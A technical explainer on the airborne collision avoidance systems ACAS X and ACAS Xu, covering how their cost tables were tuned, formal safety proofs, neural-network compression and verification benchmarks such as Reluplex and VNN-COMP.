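A real table has to represent continuous distances and speeds with a finite grid. The 2011 vertical table had a grid point for every 100 ft of relative altitude and every 250 ft/min of vertical rate, which gave 4,815,720 states in all. The calculation also replaced the normal distribution of accelerations with five possible outcomes. In any second, one of the two aircraft accelerates up or down by about 5.2 ft/s², or neither does. These outcomes have the same variance as the normal distribution but leave out stronger accelerations and any second in which both aircraft accelerate at random.

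Aircraft are rarely exactly at a grid point, so the system interpolates between the nearest ones. At a relative altitude of 130 ft, for example, it adds 70% of the score for 100 ft to 30% of the score for 200 ft. This can make the system choose an option that is not the best at any of the surrounding points. Suppose that climb, no advisory and descend score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at one grid point, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 at the next. Lower scores are better, so a climb is best at the first point and a descent at the second. Halfway between them the scores are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, so the system gives no advisory.

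To keep the table small, the designers also reduced all motion in the other dimension to the single number *τ*. A vertical table records only how soon the aircraft will lose horizontal separation, not where the intruder is horizontally. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) gives table sizes for run 13 of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners. One table of 698,819 points handles the horizontal geometry, and another of 38,053,125 points holds the scores for vertical advisories. A single table for every combination would need 648,591,384,375 points, nearly 17,000 times as many as the two together. This simplification later caused trouble because *τ* shows only when the aircraft come close, not how long they stay close. Two aircraft on nearly parallel paths can remain within 500 ft of each other horizontally for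 many seconds.

The table also assumes that the system knows the state exactly. In flight, ACAS X instead averages the scores over several possible states, a method called QMDP. In the altitude example, suppose one second is left and *x* is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Giving no advisory scores 0.25. A climb scores 0.10 in one case and 0.60 in the other, an average of 0.35, and a descent has the same average. The system therefore gives no advisory, although it would give one if it knew which aircraft was higher. QMDP is an approximation because the stored scores assume that all uncertainty disappears after the present second.

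Before choosing an advisory, the system adds *online costs* to the scores, such as a cost for descending near the ground. Katz and colleagues describe how these costs also coordinate two equipped aircraft. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Turn Left". The other aircraft then adds a large cost to every advisory that conflicts with the message. Online costs let designers add requirements without recomputing the table, but the advisory with the lowest total may no longer be optimal in the MDP.

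### What an optimal table allows

The designers could have designed the table for the worst case instead of the average. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos considered systems that alert whenever any possible manoeuvre by the intruder would lead to an NMAC. They objected that such systems alert too often, which makes pilots less likely to comply and can push aircraft into the path of others. This is a strong reason to use expected cost, but that choice means the designers never required the table to prevent every avoidable NMAC.

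The 2011 penalties are 1 for an NMAC and 0.01 for a new alert. Ignoring the smaller penalties, an alert is worth issuing only if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than one percentage point. Designers can reduce NMACs by lowering the alert penalty, but this produces more alerts.

Plots of the optimal advisories show two areas where the system gives no advisory even though the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude. One occurs early in an encounter between two level aircraft because, as in the altitude example, it is better to wait until it is clear whether the intruder will end up above or below.

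The other area is more surprising because it covers the last few seconds before a collision. Katz and colleagues explain that neither a climb nor a descent can prevent the collision by then, so an advisory would add a penalty without any benefit. The altitude example gives the same result if the pilot has only a one-in-six chance of responding in the final second. A climb at *x* = 0 then scores 0.1 + 1/6 × 0.25 + 5/6 × 0.50, or about 0.56, while no advisory scores 0.50.

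von Essen and Giannakopoulou call this area an artefact of the costs and point out that "clear of conflict" could mislead a pilot who is about to collide. I.e. the same output can mean that there is no danger or that no advisory is worth its cost. They calculated that the chance of ending up in such a situation was at most 0.3% from any of the starting states they considered, which were 40 seconds before the aircraft met. The area also complicates verification, because a rule that the system must always give an advisory before a collision would be false for the optimal table.

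### How the designers chose the costs

The mathematics finds the best table for a given set of costs, but it can't determine which costs are right. Over nine rounds of tuning, the ACAS Xa team judged each table by how safe it was, how much it disrupted normal traffic and how acceptable it was to pilots. Holland and colleagues report that the team required ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every measure. The tests used encounter models and more than 100,000 encounters around busy US airports in which TCAS had given alerts.

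The first table gave nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second reversal infinite. The final table gave about two-thirds fewer reversals than TCAS. But an infinite penalty rules out a second reversal even when one would prevent an NMAC, so the team gave up some possible safety to get advice that pilots would trust.

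Pilots are also reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them, even when crossing its altitude is the safest option. The first table advised 54% more of these crossings than TCAS, and the last one advised 53% fewer. But the new system had to strengthen its advisories 6% more often than TCAS, because it starts with the mildest advisory that should work. The team accepted this, despite its general requirement, because it meant fewer disruptive alerts.

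Penalties and rewards can also have unintended effects. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou found encounters in which their rebuilt system told the pilot to climb, cancelled the advisory, and a second later told the pilot to descend. They suggest this may have happened because cancelling an advisory earned a small reward, so cancelling it and starting a new one could carry a slightly smaller total penalty than reversing it. The penalty for reversals would then have encouraged a sequence at least as confusing for the pilot as a reversal.

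Their experiments with finer grids show that the effect of a given set of costs also depends on the grid. They kept the costs of the 2011 system and recomputed the table on finer grids, expecting fewer NMACs, but got significantly more NMACs and fewer alerts. The new tables did have a lower expected cost, as they should in theory, but the reduction came from using the more precise information to avoid alerts. After choosing new costs for the finer grids, the two researchers cut the probability of an NMAC by about 15% compared with the original table.

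They therefore recommend starting from targets, such as a maximum NMAC probability and a maximum alert rate, and having a computer search for costs that produce a table meeting them. In their tests, the search always found such a table or proved that none existed. This makes the trade-off more explicit, but people still have to choose the targets.

### Calculating the probability of failure

Simulation samples some of the possible encounters, whereas *probabilistic model checking* calculates the probability of an event from every state of a model. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou applied this method to their rebuilt vertical system. The probability of an NMAC was at most 6.92 in 10,000 from any starting state. If the pilot always responded immediately, it was at most 2.3 in 100 million, about 30,000 times lower. Nearly all the NMACs in the model therefore happened because the pilot responded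 late or not at all.

In the most likely failures in which the pilot responded promptly, the intruder changed its vertical rate twice at unlucky moments. In one case, the ownship was climbing steeply from 1,000 ft below and would have passed well above the intruder. The intruder then began to climb, so the system advised a descent. Just then the intruder's climb began to weaken, and the ownship could not get far enough below it in time.

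These probabilities are exact for the grid, but the grid introduces error. With the 2011 table, the calculated probability of an NMAC was 4.85 in 10,000 on a grid twice as fine as the original and 2.90 in 10,000 on the finest grid. Simulating nearly 39 million encounters with continuous motion gave about 2.5 in 10,000. The coarse grids therefore made the table look less safe than it was in the continuous model. The calculation also used the MDP's assumptions about pilots and intruders, so it couldn't show whether those were wrong.

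### Proofs that an advisory is safe

Jeannin and colleagues built their own model of the encounter instead of using the MDP. Their model is a *hybrid system*, which combines continuous motion with sudden events such as a new advisory. For each advisory, they worked out a *safe region*, a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who obeys the advisory can't have an NMAC. They proved that these regions are safe with KeYmaera, a program that checks every step of a proof about a hybrid system. They then compared the table's advisories with the safe regions.

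Suppose two level aircraft are approaching head-on at the same altitude, and the ownship receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at no less than a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. The slowest permitted climb gains 100 ft in about 5.6 seconds. Every other permitted climb is at least as high at every moment, so a proof about the slowest one covers them all. The advisory is therefore safe if the aircraft are more than 5.6 seconds from coming within 500 ft of each other horizontally. At a closing speed of 800 ft/s, they must be nearly 5,000 ft apart.

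If the pilot takes three seconds to comply, the time needed rises from 5.6 seconds to about 17, because the proof has to allow for anything the pilot might do in that time, including accelerating downwards at a third of *g*.

The proofs assume that the ownship has perfect information, that neither aircraft turns, and that the intruder also keeps a constant vertical rate and has no collision avoidance system. The comparison with the table leaves out online costs. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, criticise earlier analyses for restricting the intruder so severely, because this limits how far their guarantees apply in real airspace. The failures still matter, because a collision avoidance system ought to cope with an intruder that flies straight.

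Jeannin and colleagues counted a grid point as a *counterexample* if its advisory was outside the safe region and another advisory would have been inside. With a three-second delay, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the 648.6 billion points. The other 97.7% includes points where no advisory could be proved safe. The 2.3% is not the probability of bad advice in flight, because the grid covers rare and common situations alike.

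Many counterexamples were also less serious than they appear, because the proofs required each advisory to be safe if the pilot followed it forever, whereas ACAS X can change its advice every second. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore also tested whether each advisory was "safeable", meaning that a later advisory could still prevent an NMAC. It ran both tests with sixteen combinations of pilot delay and acceleration.

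| Test | Grid points covered | Counterexamples | Points with no provably safe choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe if followed forever | About 196 billion | 14.8–15.5 billion | 10.4–13.5 billion |
| Safeable by a later advisory | About 648 billion | 32–899 million | 11.0–14.2 billion |

Allowing for later advisories removed the great majority of the counterexamples. The rest are more worrying, because the first advisory may leave no way out. In one case, both aircraft were descending, with the intruder 300 ft above the ownship and descending faster. They were 1,500 ft apart horizontally and closing at only 90 ft/s. The table's advisory was to maintain the ownship's descent of 2,000 ft/min. Even the strongest descent the system could then advise, 2,500 ft/min, was too slow to stay clear of the intruder, while an immediate climb would have kept the aircraft apart.

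Even a perfect result would not have proved the table safe. The team checked only the grid points, and interpolation can produce a different advisory between them, so they describe the comparison as a thorough test and not a verification. The results also concern vertical advisories, so they prove nothing about ACAS Xu's horizontal table.

### What the developers did with the findings

The FAA sponsored this work as part of the development of ACAS X, and the researchers passed their counterexamples to the developers. In one, the ownship was climbing and would have safely crossed the altitude of a descending intruder. The table gave the advisory "Do Not Climb", which led to an NMAC about 20 seconds later. The researchers traced the fault mainly to poor estimates of when the aircraft would come close horizontally, and the developers began to improve these estimates.

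The developers had found a very similar fault through simulation. But Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2017) report in *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics* that the comparison revealed hundreds of millions of unsafe conditions that standard simulation and testing had missed. The researchers also turned counterexamples into test encounters for the complete system, which resolved many of them with later advisories.

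Kouskoulas and colleagues belonged to the team responsible for independent verification of ACAS X. They extended the proofs to aircraft that turn and accelerate, and to encounters in which both aircraft have ACAS X. They examined 589,560 states in a prototype and found 29,295 where the advice was not provably safe but better advice existed. When they simulated those 29,295 states with the full system, its advice caused near mid-air collisions in 3,301.

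All 3,301 had low or moderate horizontal closing speeds, between 10 and 200 ft/s. At 100 ft/s, two aircraft can stay within 500 ft of each other horizontally for ten seconds. The team concluded that the system's assumptions about how long aircraft stay close were wrong. In 2017, the developers were working on this problem for the final version.

Jeannin and colleagues had also discussed with the developers how to build the safe regions into ACAS X. The designers could give unsafe advisories a prohibitive penalty in the MDP, add an online penalty for them, or have a separate program check each advisory and replace it if necessary. A separate check gives the strongest guarantee, as long as the assumptions of the proof hold, but it adds another component to the system. A large penalty fits more easily into the existing design, but someone has to choose its size.

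The developers did not intend to remove every counterexample, since some reflected a deliberate choice to avoid disruptive alerts. Kouskoulas and colleagues therefore stopped trying to prove the whole system safe. Instead, they worked to identify where its advice was safe or dangerous and describe the trade-off the designers had made.

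## What does a proof about a single network establish?

A proof about a single prototype network shows that for every input *x* in a set *X*, the output N(*x*) lies in a set *Y*. It concerns only a fixed function from five inputs to five scores, so it needs no model of how pilots and aircraft behave. Jeannin and colleagues needed such a model before they could call an advisory safe.

*X* is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input variable. *Y* is usually a comparison between scores. For the property that the network never advises "clear of conflict", *Y* contains every set of five scores in which some other advisory has the lowest. Because *X* contains infinitely many inputs, testing cannot cover it. A verification tool instead searches for a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output is outside *Y*. It may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

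### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider an invented network with one input, *x*, and two ReLU units:

*a* = max(0, *x* − 1)

*b* = max(0, 2 − *x*)

The score for "clear of conflict" is *a* + *b*, and the score for a turn is always 0.5. The network gives the advice with the lowest score. The claim is that it advises a turn for every *x* from 0 to 3, so *a* + *b* must be greater than 0.5 throughout that range.

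One quick approach is to bound each unit separately. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 2, so their sum lies between 0 and 4. These bounds are too loose to rule out a sum below 0.5 because they don't account for both units depending on the same *x*.

A solver can get an exact answer by splitting the problem into cases according to which units are active. A unit is active when it passes on the number it receives and inactive when it outputs zero. Within each case, the network is a linear formula.

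| Unit *a* | Unit *b* | Values of *x* | Score for "clear of conflict" | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Active | 0 to 1 | 2 − *x* | 1 |
| Active | Active | 1 to 2 | (*x* − 1) + (2 − *x*) = 1 | 1 |
| Active | Inactive | 2 to 3 | *x* − 1 | 1 |
| Inactive | Inactive | None, since *x* can't be both at most 1 and at least 2 | | |

The score for "clear of conflict" is never below 1, so the claim is true. If a turn scored 1.2 instead of 0.5, the claim would be false, and the solver could return *x* = 1.5 as a counterexample.

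The solver doesn't need to examine all four cases. If *a* is inactive, *x* is at most 1, so 2 − *x* is at least 1 and *b* must be active. Such shortcuts are essential for the prototype networks, because 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive.

### From two units to 300

Earlier specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced a solver that could prove properties of the prototype networks. (Guy Katz, the first author, is not the Katz of the 2025 review of collision avoidance systems.)

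Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, and lets their values violate the ReLU function temporarily while it searches for a counterexample. It corrects these violations one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only after correcting it five times. It also tightens the bounds on each variable during the search. The team often found that after Reluplex had split about 10% of the units, the bounds determined which case applied to each of the others.

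Reluplex solved all eight simple test queries within a four-hour limit, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three. But the verification problem is NP-complete, so the team expected Reluplex to perform poorly in the worst case.

### Two properties and their exact limits

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. Property 3 is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. Property 2 is that the network never ranks "clear of conflict" as the worst of the five options when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship.

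| | Property 3: ahead and approaching | Property 2: distant and slow |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | At least 55,947.691 ft (9.2 nautical miles) |
| Direction of the intruder | Within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead | Any |
| Relative heading of the intruder | At least 3.10 radians (177.6° to 180°) | Any |
| Speed of the ownship | At least 980 ft/s (581 knots) | At least 1,145 ft/s (678 knots) |
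| Speed of the intruder | At least 960 ft/s (569 knots) | At most 60 ft/s (36 knots) |
| Required output | "Clear of conflict" doesn't have the lowest score | "Clear of conflict" doesn't have the highest score |
| Result | True for all 42 networks tested | True for 1 network, false for 35 |

For property 3, the team left out the three networks used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds remain before the aircraft lose vertical separation. It tested property 2 only on the 36 networks used when the previous advisory was a turn.

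The exact limits are much narrower than the plain-language versions suggest. Property 3 applies only when both aircraft are flying faster than airliners normally cruise. It leaves out a head-on intruder at 1,900 ft, an intruder 4° to one side, and any encounter with a glider, helicopter or light aircraft. It includes a relative heading of 179° but not the mirror image, −179°. The inputs it covers make up about one part in 40 million of the full input range that the team used for another property.

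The box for property 2 is larger, at about one part in 5,000, and includes intruders in every direction. A balloon or a paraglider could be slow enough to count as the intruder. But the ownship must fly slightly faster than the speed of sound at sea level, so the property never applies to an unmanned aircraft flying at 200 knots.

These fractions aren't frequencies, but they do show how little of the network's behaviour each proof covers.

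### What the proofs leave out

These proofs don't model how the aircraft move, so they can't show that an advisory works. Property 3, for example, rules out "clear of conflict" but allows any of the four turns, so a network that always turned the ownship towards the intruder would satisfy it.

The proofs also don't cover later advisories. Under property 3 the aircraft close at 1,940 ft/s or more, so they cross the 300 ft between the two distance limits in about 0.15 seconds. A system that chooses an advisory once per second makes at most one decision in that time, and usually none. Each advisory also helps determine which network is used the next second. Even separate proofs about all 45 networks wouldn't show that together they give a sensible sequence of advisories, and Bak and Tran found sequences that end in near collisions.

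Sensor error is missing because *X* describes the numbers that reach the network, which may differ from the true positions and speeds. A proof can allow for some error if *X* is large enough to contain every measurement the sensors might produce. Katz and colleagues also tested *local robustness*, which means no change up to a given size in the inputs alters the advisory. They tested one network at five arbitrary input points. At three of them, no change of up to 0.1 in each input value altered the advisory, but at the other two a change of 0.05 could. A proof of local robustness is useful for bounded errors, but it covers only inputs close to the chosen point.

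A solver also cannot determine whether a property is worth proving. The team wanted to check that the networks don't advise unnecessary turns, that regions with one advisory don't contain stray points with another, and that strong turns don't appear when the aircraft will stay vertically separated for a long time. These properties are reasonable, but none of them states that the aircraft will avoid a collision. The team suggested combining Reluplex with the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues to verify that following the advisories prevents collisions.

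### Unhelpful proofs and harmless violations

Property 3 is true of all 42 networks tested, but the advisory it requires comes too late to help. At the lowest permitted speeds, two aircraft 1,800 ft apart come within 500 ft in about 0.7 seconds. Without a turn, they would pass within about 150 ft of each other horizontally, and even an immediate strong turn moves the ownship only about 22 ft sideways before they meet. If they are at the same altitude, they therefore have an NMAC whatever the network advises.

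In the networks for five seconds or more until loss of vertical separation, however, the same geometry alone doesn't justify an alert. If both aircraft keep flying straight, they pass each other while still vertically separated and are more than 7,000 ft apart by the time that separation ends. An alert might still guard against a wrong estimate of that time.

Property 4 is more useful. It also forbids "clear of conflict", but in this case the ownship is overtaking the intruder. The ownship has 2 to 6.5 seconds before it comes within 500 ft of the intruder, and in the slower cases a strong turn can move it far enough to matter.

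A property can also be too weak to determine the advisory. Property 1 uses the same box as property 2 and requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four. It also found that property 2 is false for 35 networks, so at least 31 networks satisfy property 1 and violate property 2. In these networks, the score for "clear of conflict" is within the limit throughout the box but is the worst of the five somewhere in it.

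Katz and colleagues judged the 35 violations acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft already turning may keep turning even when the intruder is far away. The two aircraft can't have an NMAC for at least 44 seconds, which leaves time for dozens of further decisions. The judgement seems right for this intruder, although a needless turn is a nuisance and might bring the ownship closer to other traffic. The judgement also shows that property 2 was a guess about how the networks ought to behave, which the team gave up when the networks behaved differently.

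The team treated a violation of property 8 as a real fault. The property requires the network to continue a weak left turn or advise "clear of conflict" when the aircraft is already making that turn and has a large vertical separation from the intruder. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither, contradicting the score table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. In both cases, people who understood the system had to decide whether the violation mattered.

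### How far researchers have solved the original queries

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verification tools every year since 2020 and still uses the ten properties from 2017. Properties 1 to 4 apply to all 45 networks, including those the Reluplex team left out, and properties 5 to 10 apply to one network each. This gives 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 queries.

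*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools solved all 186 queries and found the property true in 139 cases and false in 47. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same totals for the three tools that solved every query in 2026, two of which were not among the three from 2025.

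The tools have also become much faster. Reluplex needed 394,517 seconds to prove property 1 for 41 networks, an average of about 2.7 hours each. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per query. One of the successful tools, PyRAT, solved each of the first 45 queries in under three seconds, not counting startup time. The hardware was different, so not all of the improvement comes from better algorithms.

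Some of the queries are now easy enough that SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool its developer wrote as a baseline, solved 92 of the 186. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used an AI coding assistant to build Vibecheck, which solved all 186, in two months. One of them is Bak, who also co-wrote Bak and Tran.

For networks of this size, the proof is no longer the difficult part. In 2026 the competition added other questions about ACAS Xu networks, as two sets of 50 queries in a new format that can express properties involving more than one network. One tool, α,β-CROWN, solved all 100.

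### Real numbers and rounding errors

These proofs usually assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round. They mostly use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different processors may add the terms of a sum in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different scores on different machines. If two scores are nearly tied, this can change the advisory.

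Rounding can affect both the network and the solver. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because calculating with exact fractions is usually at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 of its main calculation steps, it measured the accumulated error and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these checks increased confidence in the results but didn't guarantee them. The 2017 results are therefore weaker than mathematical proofs, although the method is sound in exact arithmetic.

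The organisers of VNN-COMP 2025 documented cases in which rounding misled verification tools. A tool found an input that violated the property on the hardware it ran on, but the same input gave a different output on other hardware and might not violate the property there. Kaulen and colleagues write that they had not seen this problem in earlier competitions.

They therefore scored the tools twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth. Under the second rule, a tool that correctly proves a property can lose points because another tool has found an input that almost violates it. Excluding SobolBox, which relies on sampling and doesn't aim for guaranteed proofs, the number of answers judged wrong across the main benchmarks rose from 7 to 58 under the second rule. The ACAS Xu results were the same under both rules.

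In 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample on a fixed version of the same software. The input had to lie exactly within *X*. If the output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the organisers didn't penalise other tools for having proved the property on the basis of that counterexample. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference software also rounds its results.

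False proofs are a greater danger than false counterexamples, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. PyRAT's developers say its calculations account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The competition's organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check, an idea Katz and colleagues suggested in 2017. A checked proof would still need some allowance for rounding on the aircraft's computer. In the two-unit example, "clear of conflict" loses by at least 0.5, so tiny errors can't change the advisory. A proof of such a margin is much more useful than one that allows a near tie.

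### How often does a property fail?

A single counterexample makes a property false, whether the network fails at one point or across half the box. *Probabilistic verification* distinguishes these cases by assigning a probability distribution to the inputs and bounding the probability that an input satisfies the property.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a network violates a property by dividing the inputs into small boxes. For each box, the program uses a bounding method called CROWN to try to prove that the network satisfies the property everywhere or violates it everywhere. It divides the undecided boxes again, starting with the most probable, and uses sampled inputs to place the cuts near the boundary between inputs that give good outputs and those that give bad ones.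 Suppose the boxes proved good have a total probability of 90%, and those proved bad have 4%. The remaining 6% is undecided, so the probability of failure is between 4% and 10%.

The team applied the method to property 2 on nine prototype networks. The probability of failure was between 2.8% and 7.7% for network 3-1 and at most 1.5% for network 1-6. With parallel computing, each calculation took between 47 seconds and about six and a half minutes. A simpler method that always halved boxes along their longest side did not finish any of the nine within two hours.

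It is not entirely clear which property these numbers describe. Li and colleagues count an output as unsafe when "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, whereas the original property fails when it has the highest. The wording is probably a slip, because taken literally it would mean that network 1-6, which applies when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", advises turns for at least 98% of distant, slow intruders.

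The input distribution is a more serious limitation for anyone interested in flight safety. Li and colleagues chose Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions because these are the most popular models of noise, and didn't fit them to recorded encounters. A Gaussian distribution can fairly describe measurement errors around a known situation, but it doesn't describe air traffic. In the Lincoln encounter models, for example, speed depends on other features of the encounter, and turn rates change over time. A failure probability of 5% in this study therefore doesn't mean that the network gives bad advice in 5% of encounters, or even in 5% of encounters with distant, slow intruders.

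Simulated encounters would give a more realistic distribution, but the method needs the probability of every box. A simple formula gives that probability for Gaussian inputs but not for an encounter model.

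## What is guaranteed if the network agrees with the table?

If a network gives the same advisory as the score table for every input, the resulting flights are also the same. The aircraft makes the same first turn, reaches the same next state and receives the same next advisory. Every simulation and proof about the table therefore applies to the network. This is a far broader guarantee than the ten properties tested with Reluplex provide. But exact agreement is hard to reach, because the networks were introduced to save memory and some errors were accepted in return.

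### Why the table needed compressing

Dynamic programming produces a horizontal table of hundreds of gigabytes. Deleting grid points where the scores change smoothly made it 180 times smaller, but that still left 120 million states with five scores each, or more than 2 GB. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen explain that certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, and estimate that a version below 120 MB would fit existing ones.

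The simpler methods tried first included decision trees of up to 100 MB, which gave a different advisory from the table at more than 6% of grid points. A single neural network with about 600,000 weights took up 2.4 MB and differed from the table at 2.02% of grid points, or about 2.4 million states.

### How a small error changes the advice

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the table's scores. The usual choice is the mean squared error, which depends only on the size of the errors. Whether an error changes the advisory also depends on how close the best two scores are, as in this invented example (the lowest score wins):

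| | Strong left | Strong right | Clear of conflict | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A, table | 12.0 | 12.3 | 20.0 | Strong left |
| State A, network | 12.2 | 12.1 | 20.0 | Strong right |
| State B, table | 12.0 | 17.0 | 20.0 | Strong left |
| State B, network | 14.0 | 15.0 | 20.0 | Strong left |

Errors of 0.2 reverse the direction of the turn in state A, while errors of 2 leave the advisory unchanged in state B. The typical error of the 2.4 MB network was about 0.9, which is small for scores with a standard deviation of about 18 but large enough to change the order of two nearly equal scores. In state A this would matter little according to the table, where turning right is scored only 0.3 worse than turning left.

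Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which adds a penalty when the network rates the best advisory worse than it is or another advisory better than it is. This raised the share of the table's turning advisories that the network kept from 72–74% to 90–94%. The network still changed 6–10% of them. Its overall rate of changed advisories was much lower, at 2.02%, because the table gives "clear of conflict" at most grid points and the network rarely gets those wrong.

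The network has to output a score for each advisory, not just the best advisory, because ACAS X uses the scores for averaging and for online costs. The asymmetric loss interfered with the online costs by widening the gap between the best advisory and the next best. Suppose the previous advisory was a strong left turn, and the table now scores a weak left at 10.0 and a strong left at 10.5, where lower is better. An online cost of 1 on the weak turn, meant to stop strong turns from ending too early, makes the strong turn the better choice. If the network's scores are 9.6 and 11.0, it agrees with the table before the online cost is added, but afterwards it still chooses the weak turn while the table chooses the strong one.

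### Network and table in simulation

The researchers first compared the single large network with the table in 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise. The network had about 18% fewer NMACs and slightly fewer alerts, but it took 50 times as long to compute an advisory. With up to 30 intruders and several possible states for each, the system may need hundreds of evaluations every second.

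Forty-five small networks replaced the large one and ran slightly faster than the table. The table was also changed, because it too often cancelled a turn and then issued another. The second comparison used 10 million encounters. The small networks had 45 units in each layer, whereas the prototype networks used in verification have 50, so the simulation results don't strictly apply to the networks in the proofs.

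| System | NMACs per million encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal | Encounters with a cancelled and renewed turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *1.5 million encounters* | | | | |
| Original table | 154.6 | 55.5% | 0.74% | |
| Single large network | 127.2 | 53.1% | 0.69% | |
| *10 million encounters* | | | | |
| Updated table | 147.2 | 67.1% | 2.70% | 9.69% |
| 45 networks, first attempt | 184.6 | 56.7% | 4.75% | 7.01% |
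| 45 networks, penalty moved outside | 156.4 | 61.0% | 4.35% | 7.54% |
| 45 networks, also trained with online costs | 145.1 | 65.1% | 3.14% | 8.01% |

The first attempt had 25% more NMACs than the table. Part of the problem was a penalty that the table adds to "clear of conflict" when the aircraft is already turning and the straight-line paths would pass within 4,000 ft of each other. The penalty creates a sudden jump at the edge of this region, which a network of this kind fits badly because it computes a continuous function. The team removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output with a formula. It then trained the networks to keep the table's choice after online costs are added.

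The final networks had about 1,451 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in 10 million encounters and the table had about 1,472, a difference that could easily be chance. This supports the claim that the networks perform about as well as the table on average, but it doesn't show that they fail in the same encounters. If the networks prevented 200 of the table's NMACs and caused 200 new ones, the totals would be equal.

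Some disagreements seem to help. In one simulated encounter, the networks alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided an NMAC. According to Julian and colleagues, this happened because the table treats a state between grid points as if it were at the nearest one, so its advice changes in steps, while the networks' outputs vary smoothly.

### The table as the specification

Engineers normally verify aviation software against written requirements. Most neural networks have no complete requirements, because nobody can write down the right output for every image or sentence. A network that compresses a table is unusual because the table gives the right output for every grid point.

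In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, De Grancey and colleagues considered the ten Reluplex properties insufficient for certification and based their strategy on requiring the network to match the table instead. Where they could not prove a match, their system uses the table.

One design divides the inputs into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points of the table. For each box, a verification tool tries to prove that the network can give only advisories that the table also gives in that box. If the proof fails, the system stores the table's entries for that box. In flight, a small program checks whether the current state is in a stored box. If so, the system uses the table's entry; otherwise, it runs the network.

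The guarantee is strongest in the 87% of boxes where the table allows only one advisory. In a box on the border between left and right turns, the network may choose either turn at any point, so its advisory can differ from a table lookup.

Damour and colleagues made the problem manageable by fixing the speeds of the two aircraft at 438 and 414 ft/s and considering only aircraft without vertical separation. This left 304,000 boxes. A fast approximate tool, DeepPoly, needed about 15 minutes for each set of networks, and the exact solvers needed another 48 to 63 hours for the boxes it could not decide. Variable speeds would have produced about 36.8 billion boxes, and checking them at the same rate would have taken more than 600 years, although solvers are much faster now. The team argued, but did not prove, that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case and that the advisories are similar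 at lower speeds.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that the networks in the two best versions of this hybrid agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. It gives the sizes of the stored parts of the table as only 162 kB and 39 kB, and those of the networks as 122 MB and 218 MB. The network sizes are hard to reconcile with the design, because the smaller version has 50 units per layer, like the prototype networks, and all 45 prototype networks together need only about 2.4 MB.

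An agreement rate of 95% is also weak evidence of a good network. Beyond 10,000 ft, about 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict", so a program that always gave that output would match the table about 95% of the time there. Damour and colleagues found that agreement fell as the aircraft got closer, when the scores are nearly tied and the advice matters most. This is a good reason to store every failure instead of relying on a high average.

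### Grid points and the space between them

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), applied the same idea to HCAS and VCAS. They ran the networks at every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. Unlike proving agreement over boxes, this needs no solver.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
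| Average agreement of the networks alone | 99.65% | 97.77% |
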